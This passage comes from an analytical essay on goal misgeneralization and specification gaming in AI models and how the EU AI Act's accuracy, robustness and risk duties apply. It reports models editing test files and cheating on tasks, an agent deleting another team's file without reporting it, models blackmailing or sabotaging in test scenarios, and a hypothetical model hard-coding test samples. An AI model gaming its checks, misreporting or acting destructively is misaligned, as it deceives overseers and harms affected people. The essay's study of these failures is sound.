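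Koch and colleagues check whether the system still scores highly on its training reward, but this also doesn't settle whether reward-seeking is goal misgeneralization or specification gaming. A reward-seeking model scores highly wherever a grader is present, which looks like specification gaming. The check can't be applied where there is no grader, because there is no score.

Approval may not be the model's goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seeking is plausible, so are several similar motivations, which carry different risks. For example, a model might satisfy its grader only to avoid being changed by further training. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers this case because, while someone is checking, such a model behaves the same way as one that wants approval.

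Two models that Redwood Research trained are easier to classify. Their graders accepted any code that passed its tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. This is specification gaming, because the feedback was wrong. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and measured how far one choice of coding style shifted towards the grader. The average shift was 86 percentage points for the retrained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points after retraining, compared with 2 before. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than test editing.

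### How often agents cheat

Developers can measure cheating without knowing its cause. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, so rates can differ widely between models from the same developer.

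As with the coin agent, an average can hide a serious problem. A model that cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23 would also score 8.0 per cent.

Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent may have learned from faulty graders that only free space counts, or it may equally have had correct feedback on tasks where nobody else needed the files, which would make this goal misgeneralization. Gray Swan tests finished models and not their training, so its results also leave the cause unclear.

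The rates also depend on how cheating is defined. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

### Why varied training can help or hurt

In the coin game, moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels made the failure much rarer. But more varied training may make reward-seeking more common.

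*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even if reasoning about reward is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominate by the end. If 10,000 training updates are split evenly among 10 kinds of task, the skill specific to each task gets 1,000 updates, but with 1,000 kinds of task it gets only 10. A habit that helps on every task can benefit from all 10,000 updates in both cases. A comment on the paper adds the condition that the habit must transfer between tasks more easily than the model can learn the separate skills.

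Measurements could show whether this happens in real training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework applies whether the feedback is right or wrong, so it is not itself evidence of goal misgeneralization or specification gaming.

The game results are consistent with the hypothesis about variety, because moving the coin made the two goals earn different rewards. An agent that ran to the end of the level lost points, and training corrected it. Adding another coding task with a good grader doesn't distinguish between writing good software and satisfying the grader, since both earn full marks. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, the share of distinguishing levels stays at zero however many such tasks the developers add. Their minimax-regret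 training wouldn't help either, because a model that perfectly satisfies the grader has no regret when regret is measured by the grader's score.

Tasks with a bad grader distinguish the goal of solving the task from the goal of satisfying the grader, but they reward the second, so adding more of them would strengthen the wrong goal. Suppose the grader misjudges 1 task in 100, failing the honest solution and passing a trick. A model that always solves the task honestly scores 0.99 on average, while a model that always satisfies the grader scores 1.

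So variety helps if it includes situations in which the unintended goal earns less. For a reward-seeking model, a better judge has to score some of the tasks that the usual grader misjudges. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach the model what this particular judge rewards.

### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic ran into a related problem when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used scenarios that gave a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of extra examples and measured how often it misbehaved.

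| Extra training data | Misconduct in the test scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model resists | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like those in the test eventually almost eliminated misconduct on the test, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better in those audits, although in its training data the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Misconduct was 19 per cent when the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

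Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same weakness. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

This result comes closer to goal misgeneralization than the results for o3 or Gray Swan's agents. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the misconduct was not mainly caused by Anthropic accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted by itself with tools. They think that in this new setting it fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, such as science fiction about ruthless machines. If they are right, the safety feedback was correct but didn't cover enough situations, and the model competently did the wrong thing. It is less clear that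 a single misgeneralized goal explains the blackmail, sabotage and false accusations.

More varied training helped here too. Kutasov and colleagues added more complex instructions to their chat-based safety training, along with descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and misconduct in the test scenarios then fell faster. With these additions, the training rewarded good behaviour in more kinds of situation, much as moving the coins did. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

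### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 15 doesn't apply to a language model by itself, because a model becomes part of a system in the Act's sense only when someone adds components such as a user interface. Models have their own rules, and the strictest apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that stems from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

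Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Unlike Article 15, these rules have applied since August 2025. Article 55 sets no level of accuracy and has no counterpart to Article 15's phrase "as resilient as possible".

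Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter lists model propensities that signatories have to consider as possible sources of systemic risk, and it lists wrong goals separately from unreliability. One entry is misalignment with human intent, another is lack of performance reliability, and a third groups goal pursuit with harmful resistance to goal changes and with power-seeking.

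The list covers propensities that signatories should look into, but does not ban any of them. A provider that found its model satisfying graders at the expense of what its developers intended would have to consider whether this could contribute to a systemic risk. The Code treats loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, as one such risk and links it to misalignment. Occasional cheating on coding tasks would not amount to loss of control.

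Reward-seeking also makes Article 55's evaluations harder to trust, because a model that behaves well when it expects grading may do well in them. Signatories to the Code are asked to use test methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, which addresses part of this problem. Højmark and colleagues' method could serve this purpose, though they doubt it will keep working on models that can detect changes to their beliefs.

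### One coding model in two settings

Suppose a coding model sometimes exploits loopholes in its tests when it can't write code that passes them legitimately. One company sells it as a general programming tool, and another builds it into a system that decides claims for a public benefits office.

The programming tool is outside both duties, even if it cheats often, because writing software is not a use listed in Annex III. This changes if the company markets the tool for high-risk uses, such as deciding benefit claims directly. If the model has systemic risk, its developer must also comply with Article 55. The developer would breach that article if it never tested for such tendencies or ignored results that indicated a systemic risk. Customers who receive bad code have to rely on their contracts and other law.

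The benefits system is high-risk. Whenever the eligibility rules change, the model rewrites the program that decides claims, and the new version goes into use once it passes a test on 200 sample claims. One month the model can't get a new income rule to work. Instead, it writes a program that recognises the 200 samples and returns the expected answers, which scores 100 per cent on the test. If one real claim in five involves the new rule and the program gets half of those wrong, its accuracy in use is 90 per cent.

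The system breaches the accuracy duty if the company promised decisions that follow the rules and declared a score from samples the model could read, because that score measures how well the model satisfied the test. The late version of o3 suggests that a model may also work honestly in an acceptance test because it expects someone to grade honesty, and less honestly in daily use. The company should therefore measure accuracy on actual decisions as well. It also shouldn't rely on a test it used for training, given what Kutasov and colleagues found.

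Whether the robustness duty applies depends on what was wrong with the test. If a clerk entered a wrong expected answer and the model wrote a program to match it, the system contains an error even on the narrow reading. If the samples were correct but the model memorised them, the duty applies only on the wider reading.

On either reading, the company could have foreseen the problem, since Gray Swan and others publish cheating rates. It could also prevent the problem cheaply by storing the samples where the model can neither read nor change them, keeping a second set in reserve, and having a caseworker check some decisions after each update.

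These checks would still be needed with a model that rarely cheats. If the chance of cheating in one update is *p*, the chance that it happens at least once in 12 monthly updates is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹². With Gray Swan's lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, this is about 9 per cent. With 8.0 per cent it is 63 per cent, and with 62.8 per cent cheating is practically certain. The actual rates for benefits software could be different, but even the lowest rate here leaves a risk that a hidden set of samples would greatly reduce.

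| Setting | Accuracy duty | Robustness duty |
|---|---|---|
| General programming tool | Outside the duty | Outside the duty |
| Part of a benefits system, with samples the model can read | Breach under stated conditions | Breach under stated conditions |
| Part of a benefits system, with hidden samples and checks on real decisions | Pass, if the declared level holds and is appropriate | Pass, if the checks catch most gamed updates |

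The company that built the benefits system is responsible for these breaches as its provider. Under Article 53, the model's developer must inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. A developer that knows how often its model will game a test should include that rate, and the company should ask for it before letting the model rewrite the rules for benefit claims.

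## Whether the law should separate a wrong goal from a lost skill

The accuracy duty applies to the provider of the benefits system whether its model had the goal of satisfying the test or couldn't write the program. The verdicts on the other cases also depended on the purpose, the metric and the trigger, and an assessor could reach them without deciding whether the system had a wrong goal or had lost a skill.

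Researchers give the difference between a wrong goal and a lost skill much more weight than the law does. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as a subset of robustness failures, but one that can do more harm than the rest. Langosco and colleagues call it a "natural category" with its own causes and problems, as adversarial examples are. Both groups were classifying failures for other researchers. Nolte and colleagues, who do write about the law, analyse the robustness duty without mentioning goal misgeneralization. None of the three groups argues for or against a separate legal category, but both sides could use their findings.

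### The argument that the present categories suffice

The argument against a new category has three premises:

1. The Act protects people from harmful performance, whatever produced it.
2. Every case of goal misgeneralization is a fall in performance under changed conditions.
3. The robustness duty covers falls in performance under changed conditions.

The Act's stated aims support the claim that only harmful performance matters. Its requirements for high-risk systems exist to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and an applicant who wrongly loses a benefit is no better off if the system lost a skill than if it had a wrong goal. But the Act sometimes distinguishes between causes. For example, it sets a slightly lower standard for attacks than for errors, probably because providers have less control over attackers. A more careful version of the claim is that a cause matters only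 when it changes what the provider ought to do.

Gopher's behavior casts doubt on the claim that performance always falls, because it asked a needless question and then gave the right answer. Nolte and colleagues explain that engineers often measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data, and a smaller gap means a more robust model. If Gopher answered problems without unknowns as accurately as problems with them, it would count as perfectly robust on this measure, even though it needlessly asked users for the value of 6.

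A defender of the present categories can reply that the Act ties performance to the intended purpose, not to the declared metric. Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal as computing the expression "with minimal user interaction", and Gopher did perform worse by that standard. But the reply works only if the provider included minimal interaction in the stated purpose. If the provider promised only correct answers, Gopher misgeneralized in the researchers' sense, but its performance in the Act's sense never fell. Goal misgeneralization therefore doesn't always lower performance under the Act.

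That exception is harmless enough, since an extra question takes the user only a few seconds. Gray Swan's storage agent, which freed up space by deleting another team's file, is more worrying. The deletion would have counted as a success on a metric that measured only free space. In a hospital's records system, such a loss could endanger patients without lowering the declared score. Article 9 would still apply, because its duty to manage risks doesn't depend on a drop in performance. The argument therefore has to rest on risk management as well as robustness.

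For a system that does not malfunction, the claim about the robustness duty holds only if "error" is read broadly. If a court read it narrowly, legislators could still close the gap without mentioning goals, by moving the words "unexpected situations" from recital 75 into Article 15(4).

### The argument for a separate category

The opposing argument also has three premises, and concludes that a provider who treats a wrong goal like any other robustness problem will underestimate it and guard against it badly:

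1. A competent agent can do worse than one that acts at random.
2. A backup that only a malfunction triggers stays silent while the agent acts smoothly.
3. A single performance score hides both facts.

The agent that followed the anti-expert did far worse than random play, so competently pursuing the wrong goal can be worse than having no skill. Langosco and colleagues explain that an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while the only risk from one that has lost its skills is accidents.

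A wrong goal can be a worse failure than a lost skill, but it isn't always, since a controller that opens valves at random can flood a town. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) expect that when advanced systems fail at long and complex tasks, their failures will often resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025 on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, and found that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or acted. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

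Risk management already takes account of such differences. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, a definition included in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water controller has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its skill and causing €50,000 of damage, and a 0.5 per cent chance of pursuing a wrong goal and causing €2 million. The expected annual damage is €1,000 from the lost skill and €10,000 from the wrong goal, so the provider should address the wrong goal first. The European Commission's text of Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for "each hazard" and overall, so the provider can't excuse a dangerous goal by pointing out that the controller rarely loses its skill.

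This is a good reply, but it assumes that the wrong goal is on the provider's list. A provider who thinks only of breakdowns will never weigh the €2 million. Enough cases have now been published that ignorance is a poor excuse. Still, people check named items more reliably than they think of unnamed ones, which is a reason to list wrong goals separately from unreliability, as the Code of Practice does.

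### Backups, votes and single scores

The premise that backups would not trigger is true only of backups that respond to anomalies. A fixed limit, such as a minimum water level, would stop even a controller that empties its wells without any anomaly, but the provider has to know which limit to set.

Another common form of redundancy is to run a model several times and combine the answers. Whether this helps depends on how the model fails, which Hägele and colleagues measure by splitting its error into two parts:

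error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are haphazard.

If a system gets a yes-or-no decision wrong in a share *p* of attempts, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). They add up to *p*, so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Suppose two benefits systems each decide 90 per cent of claims correctly. The first has an independent 10 per cent chance of error each time it decides a claim. The second always gets the same tenth of the claims wrong, perhaps because they involve a new income rule.

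| System | Correct, one attempt | Correct, majority of three | Correct, majority of five | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haphazard mistakes | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 0.9 |
| The same mistakes every time | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Voting removes most haphazard mistakes but leaves the consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of science questions and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is impractical for a system that acts in the world, because such a system usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

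The table also supports the premise about single scores, because the providers of both systems would declare 90 per cent. But Article 15 uses the plurals "levels" and "metrics", so it doesn't limit a provider to one number, and researchers who need to tell the two failures apart use additional measures.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to separate a wrong goal from a lost skill before they could call their agents' low scores goal misgeneralization. They also scored the agents in levels where the true goal and the proxy agree, to check that the agents could still play, and measured how well the agents achieved the proxy in levels where the two conflict. They found it hard to define a proxy for Keys and Chests, so they counted the keys an agent was carrying. The levels that revealed a wrong goal had at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably hoarding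 them. The results suggested that the agents had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy. An assessor could ask a provider for the same extra scores if somebody has an idea of what the proxy might be.

### The agents-and-devices test

A legal category is of little use if nobody can tell which failures belong to it. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test, adapted from work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, that compares two explanations of the path a system took. One is that the system is an agent seeking some goal. The other is that it is a device, a fixed rule that turns what it observes into a move without optimising anything.

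If *R* is a possible goal and η(*R*) is the weight it gets before anyone has seen the path, the probability of the path under goal-seeking is

*p*(path, agent) = sum over all *R* of *p*(path given *R*) × η(*R*).

The probability for devices is the same kind of sum, taken over possible devices instead of goals. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns a low reward in the new setting and its paths there are, on average, more probable for a goal-seeking system than for a device.

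Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. Each accessible square was a possible goal, and all had equal weight. An agent headed for its goal but made some random moves, and the calculation averaged over every possible proportion of random moves. A device could observe only whether an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal lay directly ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a more likely path.

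| Path | Under goal-seeking | Under devices | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorised route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

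For the misgeneralizing path, the difference of 15.9 means that goal-seeking is about 8 million times as likely an explanation as a device. A device is a slightly better explanation for the random path. The robust and misgeneralizing paths both score 0.9999, and only the reward distinguishes them.

These results show little more than that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. Langosco and colleagues scripted all four kinds of path rather than taking them from trained agents, and their capability failure was up to 50 random steps. A real system that has lost a skill may fail much less randomly, like the agent with the flipped view that got stuck near the top of the map.

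The test also needs a list of possible goals with sensible weights. Langosco and colleagues admit that such a list is generally hard to draw up and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. They also say that systems with several agents don't fit naturally into the framework, which would rule out the valve agent and its partner. Nobody could list the possible goals of a benefits assistant that can write any sentence. A market surveillance authority therefore could not use this test on the systems it would have to assess.

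### A wall the agent could walk through

An easier way to identify an agent's goal is to change one feature of the environment so that two candidate goals would lead to different behavior. Langosco and colleagues did this by making the wall at the end of the coin agent's levels permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there, or gone back to it after passing through. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

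"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also compares the critic, which estimates future reward, with the actor, which chooses the agent's moves. The actor learns from the critic's estimates during training, so we would expect the two to agree. But in a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, and the actor kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, although the reward had always been for the coin.

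An assessor who examined only the critic would therefore have named the wrong goal. This hardly affects the verdict on the coin agent, since both goals lead it past the coin. But it would matter if a legal category required the assessor to identify the goal, because two parts of the same network would support different answers.

This kind of experiment needs a situation the agent never faced in training, which here was the permeable wall. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, as in the proof by Friedl and colleagues, a longer test under familiar conditions can't distinguish them.

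### Whether there is a goal to find

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One objection is that the same behavior fits goals described at different levels of detail. If a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each description can be refined further. The mazes with the yellow line raised the same difficulty, since "yellow" was too loose a description of what some agents were following. Another objection is that goal-seeking can be indistinguishable from chance, because if every path leads the mouse to the same place, moving at random works as well as the best plan.

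Some researchers doubt that looking inside a system would help separate a wrong goal from a lost skill. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than guessing. This is fairly weak evidence, because the classifier used only the raw weights of very simple networks, and other methods study a network's activity while it runs. The disagreement between a system's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates future reward, is a better reason for caution.

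Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal attributions can be useful if whoever makes them states the assumptions. Their objections are a strong reason not to make a legal rule depend on naming the exact goal, but they apply less to the rougher question of whether a system still has a skill that it isn't using for its purpose.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a practical test, from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, for telling a wrong goal from a lost skill. Testers measure a system's capabilities in controlled tasks, work out the best it could do with them, and compare that with what it does. A provider could explicitly instruct the benefits system to apply the new income rule to a few claims. If the system applies it correctly then but ignores it in ordinary claims, it hasn't lost the skill.

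Some failures would still count as both a wrong goal and a lost skill. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that set their own targets while planning and sometimes choose impossible ones. He finds the distinction between goals and capabilities sensible as a description of behaviour. But judging whether a target is feasible requires understanding whether and how the agent could reach it, which is itself a capability. An agent that misjudges feasibility may competently pursue a target it can never reach, so it looks as if it has the wrong goal when the cause is a missing skill.

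Error-incoherence doesn't settle such cases either. An agent that gets stuck in the same spot every time makes consistent mistakes without pursuing any goal. Bias also combines the effects of goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, as Hägele and colleagues point out in other terms. Repeated runs measure only the combined effect, and only when the right answer is known.

### A distinction for test methods

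A separate legal category would be hard to justify on this evidence. Paragraph 4 already requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", so a new category could hardly raise the standard. If it lowered the standard for one kind of failure, providers would have a reason to claim that their systems had failed in that way, and the available tests couldn't settle many of those claims.

The distinction is much more useful for choosing a remedy. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems to find "the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures". Taking a vote among several attempts can help with haphazard errors, but a wrong goal calls for training situations in which that goal earns less reward, or a boundary that stops the system even when it is running smoothly. A provider who can't tell which failure it has may choose the wrong remedy and believe the problem is solved.

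The European standards on accuracy and robustness are still at an early stage, and they are a better place than the Act to draw the distinction. They could require a separate score for situations in which the stated purpose conflicts with a likely proxy, similar to the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported. They could also require providers to test backups against smooth failures as well as crashes. AESIA's check of which inputs influence the output can help a provider guess the proxy. However, AESIA notes that two valid models may rely on different inputs, so an unexpected input is a reason to investigate further but does not prove that the system has a wrong goal.

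Repeated runs would be the easiest addition, because they require no theory of what a system is pursuing. Hägele and colleagues found that about 30 attempts per question were enough for stable estimates. If the same claims fail in nearly all runs, the provider knows that more copies of the model won't help and can start looking for what those claims have in common.
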